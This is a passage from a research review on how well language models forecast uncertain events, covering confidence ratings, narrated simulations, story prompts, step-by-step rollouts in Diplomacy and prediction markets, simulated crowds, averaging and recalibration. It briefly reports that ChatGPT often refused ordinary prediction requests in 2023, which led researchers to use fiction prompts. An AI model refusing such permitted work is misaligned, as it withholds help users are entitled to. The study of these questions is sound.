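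The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. The average Brier score improved from 0.620 in the least confident group to 0.423 in the most confident. Assigning a probability of one third to each of the three possible results would score 0.667. The result the models rated most likely happened in 50% of the least confident forecasts and 73% of the most confident. Confidence ratings can therefore help a user pick out the better forecasts, but they are not calibrated probabilities.

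Results were similar for newer models on the cancer-trial forecasts. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had Brier scores between 0.101 and 0.130, compared with 0.193 for the base rate. These scores may be too favorable because the models could have seen the outcomes in training. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* audits how much models rely on such outcomes.

A model asked for a probability may still give what is in effect a yes-or-no answer. In its default reasoning mode, DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223, worse than the base rate. Across six repeated runs on a smaller set of trials, 21% of its forecasts switched between 0% and 100%, though a user who made only one call would have seen complete certainty.

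For a typical trial, though, each model's repeated forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points. Totals from batches of 1,000 real simulated runs would vary only slightly less, with a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points. If narrated totals are as stable as the forecasts, their small scatter could look like evidence of real runs. Small scatter would not show that the totals are accurate, because the trial forecasts also varied little and were still 4 to 10 points too low on average.

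### Several estimates in one answer

A narrated simulation produces many imagined results within one reply. The most similar method tested is a prompt that asks for several probability estimates at once. Jhang tested such a prompt on everyday situations. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a nearby water-splashing festival should make rain less likely.

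The experiment used 240 pairs of a situation and a statement about it. For each pair, people had written one extra fact that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. Models estimated the statement's probability before and after being given each fact, in separate calls. One prompt asked for a single probability. Another asked for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely that estimate was, and Jhang took their weighted average.

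The table gives the results for the three models in the original experiment. Extreme answers are 5% or less, or 95% or more. Movement is how many percentage points the extra facts shifted the probability in the right direction. The last column is the typical standard deviation of the five estimates within one reply.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates | Spread of the five |
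|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 | 16.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 | 18.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 | 7.6 |

The five estimates differed, by more in the two small models than in GPT-6.1 Sol, even though Jhang chose not to ask for different values. Like runs listed in a single reply, however, they are not independent. Psychologists have found that averaging two guesses from the same person improves accuracy, but Jhang notes that those guesses were made at different times and were relatively independent.

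All 15 model set-ups in the full study gave fewer extreme answers when asked for five estimates. Part of the reason is that probabilities can't exceed 100%, so if a model's best estimate is 97%, its other estimates can be at most 3 points higher but may be much lower. With equal weights, estimates of 99%, 97%, 95%, 85% and 70% average about 89%. A narrated simulation of a near-certain event could give too low a probability for the same reason, if the model adds a few upsets to make its runs look varied.

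Fewer extreme answers would help an overconfident model and harm one that was right to be nearly certain. Jhang could not tell which case applied, because the situations have no true probabilities. People had recorded only whether each fact should raise or lower the estimate.

The loss of movement is a bad sign for the small models. With five estimates, Qwen3-8B moved the wrong way in 34% of cases where the new fact supported the statement, up from 14%, and OLMo-2-7B did so in 41%, up from 17%. Much of the variety in their lists was therefore noise, which hid part of the effect of the evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 2.5 points of movement and moved the wrong way about as often as before.

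The weights had some value. In 14 of the 15 set-ups, the estimate with the highest weight responded most to the new facts, followed by the weighted average and then the plain average. Jhang found this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, the estimate the model weights most heavily is more informative than a plain average of all its estimates, and a narrated simulation that counts every run equally would lose that information.

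### Prompts that come close to a narrated simulation

No published study appears to have asked models to "simulate 1,000 runs and report the share" on real questions and then scored the answers against what happened. The closest evidence is from Schoenegger and colleagues, who tested 37 changes to a plain request for a probability. Four models from 2024 answered 100 questions about events in December 2024, with no news in the prompt. A second experiment tested combinations of prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini.

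One change was to ask, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" Other changes were to ask for scenarios or for several answers within one reply. The table shows how some of these changes affected the Brier score. Negative numbers are improvements.

| What the prompt added | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| A count out of 100 similar cases | −0.014 |
| The historical frequency of similar events, then an adjustment | −0.011 |
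| Imagined scenarios in which the event does and does not happen | −0.007 |
| Three answers by different reasoning, then the most consistent one | +0.009 |
| Related statements, with new odds if each were true | +0.023 |
| A starting probability, then explicit Bayesian updates | +0.030 |
| Five candidate answers, then a choice of the best | +0.033 |

Of the 37 prompts, the request for a count out of 100 gave the largest improvement, but this is weak evidence for counting. With so many prompts, one is likely to look good by chance, and the improvement was not statistically significant in the main analysis. It was significant in a simpler analysis, but that analysis treated different models' forecasts of the same question as independent. In the second experiment, the four combinations that included this request improved the score by only 0.004 to 0.009, and these improvements were not significant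 either.

The request also differs from a simulation because it asks for a base rate, which is how often similar events happen. Asking directly for the historical frequency helped almost as much. A prompt to simulate one football match a thousand times might not lead the model to consider other matches.

Only the three prompts at the bottom of the table had statistically significant effects, and all three made forecasts worse. Two of them ask for steps similar to those a narrated simulation might include. One has the model write five candidate answers and choose among them. The other, written by expert human forecasters, has it name two or three related statements, imagine each is true, and give new odds for the event. Considering such cases separately can in theory improve a forecast, but it did not help these models.

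Newer models may handle the steps better. Filbry and colleagues report that current reasoning models can do exact Bayesian updates when the problem supplies the necessary probabilities. Real forecasting questions seldom supply them, so a model that calculates perfectly may still start from poor estimates.

Also, a prompt that helps a model weigh detailed evidence might show no benefit on these questions. Many asked whether a temperature or an interest rate would be higher a week later, and without news the models could do little more than guess. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227.

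A simple direct test would have the same models answer the same resolved questions with the same news, once by stating a probability and once by narrating a simulation. The difference in Brier score between the two methods is probably small. If it varies between questions as much as it did for the "100 similar cases" prompt (standard deviation 0.114), researchers would need about a thousand independent pairs of forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01. They would also have to record what the software executed, to avoid mistaking a real program run for a narrated simulation.

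## Stories, step-by-step predictions and simulated crowds as forecasts

The prompts in the previous section asked for a probability, sometimes after a few scenarios. A model can also simulate one future until it reaches an outcome, by writing a story set after the event, predicting the world one step at a time, or inventing a crowd of people and simulating their reactions to the news. Each simulation is a rollout, and the share of many rollouts that end in a given outcome could serve as that outcome's probability. Most experiments with these methods produced one rollout per question or measured something other than probabilities, so they are better evidence on whether rollouts are accurate than on whether the shares are calibrated.

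### Fiction set after the event

ChatGPT often refused to make predictions in 2023, so Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, compared asking it directly with asking it for fiction. The training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then ended in September 2021, so they could check its predictions about 2022. They asked directly for monthly inflation and unemployment figures. In one narrative prompt, they asked for a scene in which Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, gives a speech in October 2022 and recites the past year's figures. Two research assistants sent each prompt 50 times from separate accounts.

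Each story is one short rollout, sampled independently in its own call. For the acting prizes at the 2022 Academy Awards, the share of GPT-4's stories that named the real winner ranged from 42% (Jessica Chastain) to 100% (Will Smith). The stories got Best Picture wrong. Direct prompts did much worse, often worse than random guessing.

A handful of prizes from one evening cannot show whether such shares are calibrated. A 42% share for the eventual winner is reasonable if several actresses had a good chance, but Smith's 100% share is reasonable only if he was certain to win. The comparison also partly measures refusals, because ChatGPT declined the direct economic prompts and any forecast from the stories would therefore count as an improvement.

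The inflation figures in the economic stories depended heavily on who was speaking. Powell's figures were on average close to US consumers' expectations in a University of Michigan survey, and closer to them than to actual inflation. When the speaker was an anonymous economics professor, the figures were rarely right. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Powell's figures lower and less accurate, although the war pushed energy prices up. A forecast made by counting outcomes across such stories would therefore change with the choice of narrator, which has no effect on actual inflation.

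Pham and Cunningham also checked whether the models had seen text from 2022. Neither prompt produced that year's college basketball champion or winning lottery numbers. This makes leakage less likely, but a few later documents about the Oscars would be enough to explain Smith's 100%.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 12 models and 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events in the second half of 2024. Lu compared a direct prompt with a narrative prompt, and both included summaries of 30 news articles. The direct prompt asked for base rates, arguments on each side and a range, then a probability. The narrative prompt asked for a film script of under 150 words, set the day after the question's deadline, in which the statistician Nate Silver and the psychologist Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome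 and mention the probability their models had given it. Lu sent each prompt five times in separate calls and took the median probability.

The table gives Brier scores for eight of the models. Lu kept the 130 later questions separate because their news articles came from the day each question opened, which rules out leaks from later edits.

| Model | 334 questions, direct | 334 questions, script | 130 later questions, direct | 130 later questions, script |
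|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 | 0.198 | 0.163 | 0.198 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.179 |

On the main set, scripts worsened the scores of 11 of the 12 models. The exception, Qwen3-235B, improved by 0.005, well within the margin of error. On the later questions, both Qwen models improved and the other ten got worse. o3 lost only 0.017 there, which could easily be chance, so the size of its loss on the main set is uncertain.

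About 60% of o3's decline on the main set came from the 82 questions on economics and finance. With scripts, its score on them went from 0.135 to 0.294, which is worse than answering 50% every time. All 12 models did worse with scripts on these questions. (This count assumes that o3-pro's two rows are swapped in the published breakdown, because they match its overall scores only when exchanged.) Lu notes that these questions often split one quantity into ranges, such as inflation below 2% or between 2% and 3%. A small error in a story's made-up figure can therefore turn a yes into a no. But on the 34 later economics questions, o3 did equally well with both prompts.

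### Characters who are never wrong

The wording of Lu's prompt may explain part of the loss. Lu tells the language model that the experts' models are "NEVER wrong on any topic" and that their probabilities reflect what actually happened. If the event happened, the probability has to be above 50%, so the language model has to pick an ending and then invent a probability that matches it. Lu added the strong wording because some scripts otherwise had the experts sigh over a wrong forecast.

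Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, but in every script it happens and the experts had given it 95%. Using that 95% as the forecast gives an expected Brier score of (0.95 − 0.7)² + 0.21, or about 0.27. A direct forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21.

If the endings vary as they should, 70% of scripts end in yes and 30% in no. If those scripts give probabilities of 95% and 5% respectively, the mean over many scripts is 68%, close to the correct 70%. With only five scripts, the mean has an expected score of 0.24 and the median 0.33, because the median is always either 95% or 5%. Lu reports scores for both, and for o3 they are nearly identical (0.198 and 0.199), so o3's five scripts for a question probably tended to end the same way, as repeated best guesses would.

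Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two Claude Sonnet models were badly underconfident with scripts, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. The prompts also differ in more than the story, since the direct prompt contains a page of forecasting advice that the script prompt lacks. A 150-word script also leaves little room to weigh evidence unless the model reasons beforehand. A fairer test would give both prompts the same advice, drop the claim that the experts are never wrong, and calculate the probability from the endings of many scripts instead of taking it from the dialogue.

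### One step at a time

A story can skip from today's news to the outcome, whereas in a step-by-step rollout the model predicts the next state of the world, treats that prediction as fact, and predicts again. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested step-by-step rollouts on records of the board game Diplomacy and on trades from Polymarket.

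In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret, and the rules then determine the combined result. A program called the engine can therefore compute the next board exactly from the current board and everyone's orders.

Ni and colleagues gave models two versions of the task. In the easier version, the prompt contains every player's recorded orders, and the model only has to work out their combined effect. In the harder version, the prompt contains only one player's orders, so the model also has to anticipate what the other six players will do. A real forecast is like the harder version, where the scenario sum also requires a probability for each set of orders the other players might give.

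They prompted GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol at a low reasoning setting and fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples from each world. The table shows how often the models predicted the entire next board correctly.

| Model | With all players' orders | With one player's orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 20,000 examples | 59.7% | 20.1% |
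| Qwen3-8B, 20,000 examples | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 320,000 examples | 88.4% | 25.4% |

More examples taught the small model how the game works but hardly improved its guesses about other players. GPT-6-Sol was poor at both. When Ni and colleagues asked it to write out the other players' orders, it got 20.7% of them right. A simple base rate again did slightly better, as always predicting the order that a unit received most often in past games got 22.6% right.

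GPT-6-Sol's share of correct boards rose from 11.9% to 17.1% when the engine, rather than the model, worked out the result of the model's guessed orders. In this partly executed simulation, the model supplies the guesses and a program applies the rules. The guesses were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from applying the rules more accurately.

For the rollouts, Ni and colleagues took five consecutive rounds from each of 500 games. At every step, the model received either the true board or the board it had predicted in the previous step. They scored the fifth board with F1, which compares the predicted and true units one by one and gives 100 for a perfect match.

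| Model | All orders, true boards | All orders, own boards | One player's orders, true boards | One player's orders, own boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 91.7 | 65.7 | 85.9 | 52.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 96.4 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 97.5 | 91.9 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.9 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 55.4 |

When given all orders, GPT-6-Sol scored 96.4 if it started each step from the true board and 83.4 if it built on its own predictions. When given one player's orders, it scored 86.6 from the true board and 53.9 from its own predictions, and the fine-tuned models did little better. A forecast that nothing changes scored 81.5 in the single-step test, only 5.1 points below GPT-6-Sol's 86.6, because most units stay where they are in any one round.

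Errors accumulated, as expected in a long chain of predictions. Giving models all the orders from the real game may exaggerate this, because a model that has misplaced an army then receives orders that don't match its board. In a free rollout, the orders would at least fit the position the model had predicted.

Every model gave only its most likely next board. The experiment therefore shows that a single rollout quickly goes wrong, but not whether a thousand sampled rollouts would give calibrated probabilities.

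### Hour by hour or all at once

The Polymarket test compared step-by-step and direct forecasts of whether a price would be lower, unchanged or higher after 24 hours. For the step-by-step forecasts, models predicted the price one hour ahead, 24 times in a row. The table shows the percentage of 500 cases in which the models got the direction right.

| Model | All traders' orders, rollout | All traders' orders, direct | One trader's orders, rollout | One trader's orders, direct |
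|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 64.4 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 61.2 | 63.8 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 57.4 | 35.6 | 56.8 | 43.2 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 57.4 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 53.4 |

The fine-tuned models did 2 to 4 points better when they forecast the whole day directly than when they rolled it out hour by hour, even though the rollouts had an unfair advantage. At each hour of a rollout, the model received the real trading activity from the log and used its own predictions only for prices. The direct forecasts did not include these updates.

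The prompted GPT-6 models forecast better with rollouts than directly, but this is weak evidence that rollouts help. GPT-6-Luna's direct forecasts were bad because up to 45% of them were for no price change, which happened in only 3.6% of cases. GPT-6-Sol gained 1.8 points with all orders and 0.6 with one trader's orders. These gains are too small to distinguish from chance, and the logged activity could account for all of them. Neither rollouts nor direct forecasts predicted the size of price changes better than assuming no change.

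Ni and colleagues also made one check of calibration. They compared the average probability that models gave to an unchanged price with how often prices stayed the same over five minutes, one hour and one day. This is an easy test, because a model only has to match an average. A fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B matched the observed frequency at all three horizons. The prompted models overestimated it, by more at longer horizons.

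### Winning more often in the model than in the game

Another Diplomacy experiment comes closer to counting rollouts. DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, played one country for ten rounds. It succeeded if it ended with at least as many supply centers (the territories that decide the game) as it started with. It did so in 65.0% of 500 games against six other copies of DipNet in the real game engine.

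Ni and colleagues then replaced the engine with a language model. DipNet chose its orders based on the board the model had predicted, the model predicted the next board, and so on for ten rounds. Afterwards, the researchers replayed the same orders in the engine.

| Model in place of the engine | Orders given to the model | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | One player's | 83.6% | 39.8% |
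| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | One player's | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | All players' | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | All players' | 55.6% | 50.6% |

Counting successes over 500 games simulated inside GPT-6-Sol would have put this player's chances at 84%, when they were actually 65%. Sampling noise is only about 2 percentage points with 500 games, so more games would not have helped. The drop to 39.8% on replay overstates the error, because DipNet's country repeats fixed orders there while its opponents respond to the real board. It therefore can't adapt as it could in the other two settings.

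The imagined opponents probably offered too little resistance, which would make a plan seem more likely to succeed. In the rounds where units move and fight, no model predicted the next board better than a rule that moves the player's own units and leaves everyone else's in place.

When the model received all players' orders, the count of successes was too low instead. At least some of the failures occurred because the model produced a board that the program could not use, which counted as a failure. More training reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it. When a Qwen3-1.7B model fine-tuned on 320,000 examples simulated games from a different set of starting positions, 72.5% succeeded, compared with 62.9% in the engine.

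Using rollouts to choose between plans adds another bias. Ni and colleagues let the player generate several sets of orders, had the model predict the result of each, and picked the one with the best predicted result. With one player's orders, the predicted gain rose as the number of options increased, but the real gain did not. With more options, the model was more likely to badly overrate one of them, which the player then picked. For the same reason, if a user asks a chatbot to simulate ten strategies, the predicted success rate of the best one will probably be too high.

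The prompts did not include the map or the list of legal orders, and the GPT-6 models might have done better with more reasoning. But people in real life have many more options than a Diplomacy player, and a forecaster rarely has an engine to check the result.

### Simulated crowds

One response to the difficulty of predicting other people is to simulate them individually. MiroFish, an open-source program whose slogan is "Predict Anything", does this with language models. MiroFish's documentation lists four stages:

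1. A language model reads a text supplied by the user and extracts the people, organizations and relationships in it.
2. It writes a persona for each agent, which is a language model playing one character with its own memory.
3. The agents interact on two simulated platforms while the software updates their memories.
4. A separate agent studies the result and writes a report with the prediction.

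According to SourcePulse's *MiroFish by 666ghj*, MiroFish runs its simulation on OASIS, a framework that simulates social media with up to millions of agents. One of MiroFish's demonstrations predicts the lost ending of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century Chinese novel, so nobody can score the forecast.

A run of MiroFish is one rollout with one report at the end, however many agents take part. If 20 of 25 agents think a share price will fall, that 80% is a vote share, not the probability that the price will fall. The agents' opinions aren't independent, because one language model writes them all from the same text and the agents read each other's posts. Simulated survey respondents give the most common answer too often even though they don't talk to each other.

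A user could get a probability by running the whole simulation many times and counting how often the reports end in each outcome, but that probability would include any bias in how the characters react.

In *MiroFish*, the advertising group WPP describes trying to test MiroFish on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Before trading began each day, the testers wrote a summary of about 4,000 characters covering recent prices, economic news and market sentiment. They asked MiroFish whether the index would close higher or lower than the day before, and which five shares would rise most. For comparison, they sent the same text to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a single call.

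They planned to do this for several days, but technical problems left only one complete run, on May 14, 2026. MiroFish and the single call both predicted a fall, but the index rose by 0.77%. Neither named any of the day's five biggest gainers. MiroFish picked Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft, so it seems to have listed the largest companies rather than forecast the biggest gainers.

WPP concluded that the swarm added complexity without adding information, but warned that one day is far too small a sample. In the incomplete runs, the two methods also agreed on the direction whenever both gave one. But MiroFish used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the crowd. MiroFish also created about 25 agents instead of the 100 the testers wanted, because it sets the number of agents from the names in the text.

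Daily market direction is also a slow way to compare forecasters. It would take about 780 trading days, or three years, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a method that is right on 55% of days from a coin flip. Even a longer run would not have measured calibration, because the testers asked for up or down instead of a probability.

There seems to be no larger test of MiroFish on questions with known outcomes. Reliable Data Engineering's *What If You Could Run the Future Before It Happens?*, a favorable blog post, acknowledges that no published benchmark compares MiroFish's predictions with real events. Research on simulated societies has mostly tested other things. *SocietyBench* (2026) notes that recent systems such as SocioVerse check whether a simulated population as a whole develops like a real one, rather than forecasting how a particular event will turn out.

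*SocietyBench* scores forecasts of real social events at 125 points in time, using news and social media posts. The best of six language models scored 75.0 out of 100. Gaps on individual events reached 21.4 points on one measure, so a test on a single event can be very misleading. This is another reason to ignore impressive demonstrations of a crowd simulator on one hand-picked event.

A useful test of MiroFish would take a few hundred resolved questions, run the simulation perhaps 30 times on each, and compare the share of reports with a yes answer to a probability obtained by prompting the same model with the same text. Model costs need not be an obstacle, since WPP spent about $1 on its entire experiment. The larger problem for WPP was that the free quota on the service that stores the agents' memories ran out after three runs.

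### Predicting the crowd without its members

*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) predicts how a whole market reacts to news, without simulating individuals. One model receives recent prices and up to 30 news items and estimates which item, if any, will move the price. Another predicts the size of the move each item would cause. The forecast is the average of these moves, weighted by the first model's estimates, so it is again a sum over scenarios with no sampled rollouts.

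The system was trained on past prices from Kalshi and Polymarket and tested on prices from November 2025 onward. Where news appeared to explain the price change, the system predicted the direction correctly 84.5% of the time on Kalshi and 68.5% on Polymarket, compared with 71.1% and 53.4% for GPT-5.5. However, a model that had already seen the price change selected these cases, and a forecaster cannot identify them in advance. Over all cases, the system's average price error was slightly larger than GPT-5.5's on Kalshi (6.1 against 6.0 percentage points) and clearly larger on Polymarket (4.9 against 4.2).

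Yu and colleagues define their system as a probability distribution over the next price, but they fix its width in advance and use only its average. They scored the size of the errors, whether the system predicted the direction of the move correctly, and how well its predictions correlated with real changes, none of which measures calibration.

In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to output several possible futures with a probability for each. Their example is a seller choosing a price. If a buyer would accept $90 with probability 60% and $80 with probability 90%, the expected revenue is $54 from asking for $90 and $72 from asking for $80, so the seller should ask for $80. Given only the most likely response to each offer, the seller would expect the buyer to accept either one and would ask for $90.

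Each training example came from 50 independent rollouts that started at the same point in a conversation and took the same action, with language models playing the other people. If 30 of the 50 responses accepted the offer, the new model learned to give acceptance a probability of 60% in a single reply.

They could then compare this with other ways of predicting the same consequences, such as a seller's revenue or whether a character achieves a goal. The table shows the typical error, scaled to make different kinds of outcome comparable. The models in the first four rows had the same amount of supervised training on the same simulations.

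| Method | Negotiation | Role-play | Scenes from scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predicted future | 0.201 | 0.178 | 0.164 |
| Expected outcome stated directly | 0.171 | 0.134 | 0.158 |
| Average over 30 sampled futures | 0.145 | 0.151 | 0.169 |
| Several futures with probabilities, in one reply | 0.139 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.127 | 0.116 | 0.135 |

Averaging 30 rollouts gave a smaller error than stating the forecast directly in negotiation, but a larger one in the other two settings. Listing the possible responses with their probabilities was at least as good as either method in all three settings, and in role-play it used about a sixteenth as many tokens as 30 rollouts. This supports listing scenarios in a single reply, at least for a model trained on thousands of real counts. An ordinary chatbot asked to narrate a simulation has not had that training.

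The main evaluation measured whether the predictions helped another model make better choices, and on most measures they did. In negotiations, customers' average gain fell from 273 to 255 when Pham and colleagues replaced the predicted probabilities with equal ones, and to 244 when they kept only the most likely response. In role-play, equal probabilities made almost no difference. A probability can be useful for ranking options even if it is too high or too low, and Pham and colleagues leave calibration against observed frequencies as "a separate question".

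Fifty rollouts are also too few to measure rare responses. A reaction with a 1% chance is missing from about 60% of such batches, and when it appears, its share is at least 2%. Language models also played all the people in these conversations, in both training and testing. So even perfectly calibrated probabilities would describe how often a model such as Gemma 4 accepts an offer of $80, which may differ from how often a human customer does.

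## Averaging many forecasts: ensembles, recalibration and tournament results

A user can call a model several times, ask for a probability each time and average the answers. This takes as many calls as the yes-or-no vote in Prophet Arena, but each call returns a probability instead of a yes or no. Most prize-winning forecasting bots average several forecasts in some way, and some also correct the result with a formula based on past forecasts.

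### Five forecasts and four ways to combine them

Suppose five separate model calls return 58%, 62%, 66%, 70% and 94% as Mexico's chance of beating South Africa. These figures and the recalibration constants in the last row are made up.

| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Share of the forecasts above 50% | 100% |
| Mean | 70% |
| Median | 66% |
| Mean, then recalibration | 60% |

All five forecasts favor Mexico, so a vote gives 100%, while the mean reflects the uncertainty in each forecast. The median is less sensitive than the mean to a single extreme answer. If the highest forecast had been 99% instead of 94%, the mean would rise by one point to 71% and the median would still be 66%.

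Whenever forecasts differ, their mean is guaranteed to get a better Brier score than they do on average. On any question, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the separate forecasts minus their variance, which is 0.016 here. If Mexico wins, the five forecasts score 0.106 on average and their mean scores 0.090; if Mexico doesn't win, the scores are 0.506 and 0.490. The advantage grows as the forecasts disagree more, but the mean may still score worse than the best forecast.

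Let μ be the average probability the model would state over very many calls, s the standard deviation of its answers and q the true probability. For the mean of N independent calls, the error splits in the same way as for a count over runs:

expected squared error = (μ − q)² + s²/N

Suppose a model's answers have a mean of μ = 70% and a standard deviation of s = 8 percentage points, and the true probability is q = 60%. The expected squared error is then 0.0164 for one call, 0.0113 for the average of five and 0.0101 for the average of fifty. Averaging five calls removes most of the noise, and the remaining 0.010 comes from a bias that all the answers share.

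Averaging forecasts from different models can also reduce the bias, but only if the models err in different directions. Models trained on similar text and given the same news may all be wrong in the same way.

### Correcting a shared bias

Recalibration can reduce a bias that is similar from question to question. The best-known method, Platt scaling, replaces each forecast p with

p′ = 1/(1 + e^−(Ap + B))

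Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*. They choose the constants A and B that give the best logarithmic score on a set of earlier questions.

With A = 4 and B = −2.4, a forecast of 90% becomes 77%, 70% becomes 60% and 50% becomes 40%. These constants would suit a model if the events it forecast at 70% had happened 60% of the time. They also confine every forecast to between 8% and 83%, which makes forecasts less accurate when some events are almost certain. A common variant uses the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in place of p, so that forecasts can approach 0% and 100%.

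As long as A is positive, the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order. If a model gives a higher probability to the less likely of two events, the recalibrated forecasts will too.

### What averaging and recalibration gained

In an early test of averaging across models, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (*Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, 2024) combined the forecasts of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions and compared them with those of 925 people in a three-month tournament. The model crowd beat a benchmark that used no information, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the human crowd's.

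With so few questions, only a large difference would have been statistically significant. If the two crowds' Brier scores differed from question to question as much as they did for the "100 similar cases" prompt, the true gap would have to be nearly 0.06 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The models also leaned towards yes, and averaging cannot remove a bias they share. In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

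Dai and colleagues tested averaging and recalibration on the same 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. Each cell gives the Brier score, then the ECE. The averages use three calls for Claude and ten for the other models.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated probability | 0.146 / 0.104 | 0.157 / 0.119 | 0.158 / 0.111 | 0.185 / 0.164 |
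| Mean of several stated probabilities | 0.143 / 0.100 | 0.151 / 0.099 | 0.143 / 0.097 | 0.169 / 0.148 |
| One stated probability, Platt scaling | 0.129 / 0.034 | 0.139 / 0.051 | 0.142 / 0.079 | 0.151 / 0.094 |
| One stated probability, Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 / 0.027 | 0.135 / 0.045 | 0.133 / 0.046 | 0.137 / 0.050 |
| Token probability of "yes" | – | 0.265 / 0.265 | 0.232 / 0.230 | 0.222 / 0.220 |

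Averaging improved every Brier score but lowered the ECE by no more than 0.020. Platt scaling lowered it by 0.032 to 0.070, so most of the calibration error was a bias that repeated calls shared. Averaging also improved how well the forecasts ranked events by likelihood, which Platt scaling can't do. In pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, Qwen3-32B gave the higher forecast to the event that happened 66% of the time. Averaging raised this to 70%, while Platt scaling left it unchanged. The comparison does not include recalibrated averages, which might have combined the two benefits.

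The token probabilities in the last row have the same weakness as yes-or-no votes, because the model reasons in writing before it answers and has usually settled on one answer by the end. Llama's Brier score of 0.265 is almost equal to its 27% error rate, as it would be if nearly all its forecasts were close to 0% or 100%.

The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a language model with only one billion parameters. It takes the question and another model's forecast, and outputs a probability distribution over the event's true probability. The mean of this distribution is the recalibrated forecast, and a wider distribution represents more doubt. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but the second is much wider.

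Each question has only one outcome, which gives the calibrator little information about how wide the distribution should be. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it on human forecasts, using the spread between Metaculus forecasters and the movement of Polymarket prices. The resulting width predicted the size of forecasting errors better than the original model's stated confidence. The spread of repeated forecasts was also informative, but less so when uncertainty was high.

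Part of the improvement probably comes from learning how often the answer to such questions is yes. When Dai and colleagues gave the calibrator the question without a forecast, it scored 0.140, better than Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities. But it was much worse than Claude at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

A correction learned in this way may not suit other questions. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, Platt scaling with the old constants raised Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.148 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.116 to 0.146. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, which can adjust its correction to the question, lowered them to 0.059 and 0.061. These results are a reason to fit Platt scaling to past questions of the kind being forecast.

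On the original test questions, recalibrated Claude had a lower ECE than the human crowd (0.027 versus 0.055), but the crowd's Brier score of 0.061 was far better than Claude's. Recalibration had corrected Claude's overconfidence but had not given it the crowd's knowledge of the events.

Platt scaling produced a similar gain on live tournament forecasts. When Metaculus applied it to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, the Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

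### Multiplying evidence instead of averaging forecasts

An average forecast can be too cautious when the forecasters hold different evidence. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and each of two unrelated news reports would by itself raise that to 70%. If two forecasters have each read one report, the mean of their forecasts is 70%. Someone who has read both should say about 84%, because each report multiplies the odds by 7/3, raising them from 1 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1.

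*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a forecasting method on this rule. After an agent has collected its evidence, the model looks at each item alone, in a separate call, and labels how strongly it supports each possible answer. A program then converts the labels into likelihoods and combines them with a starting probability using Bayes' rule, so the model never states the final forecast itself.

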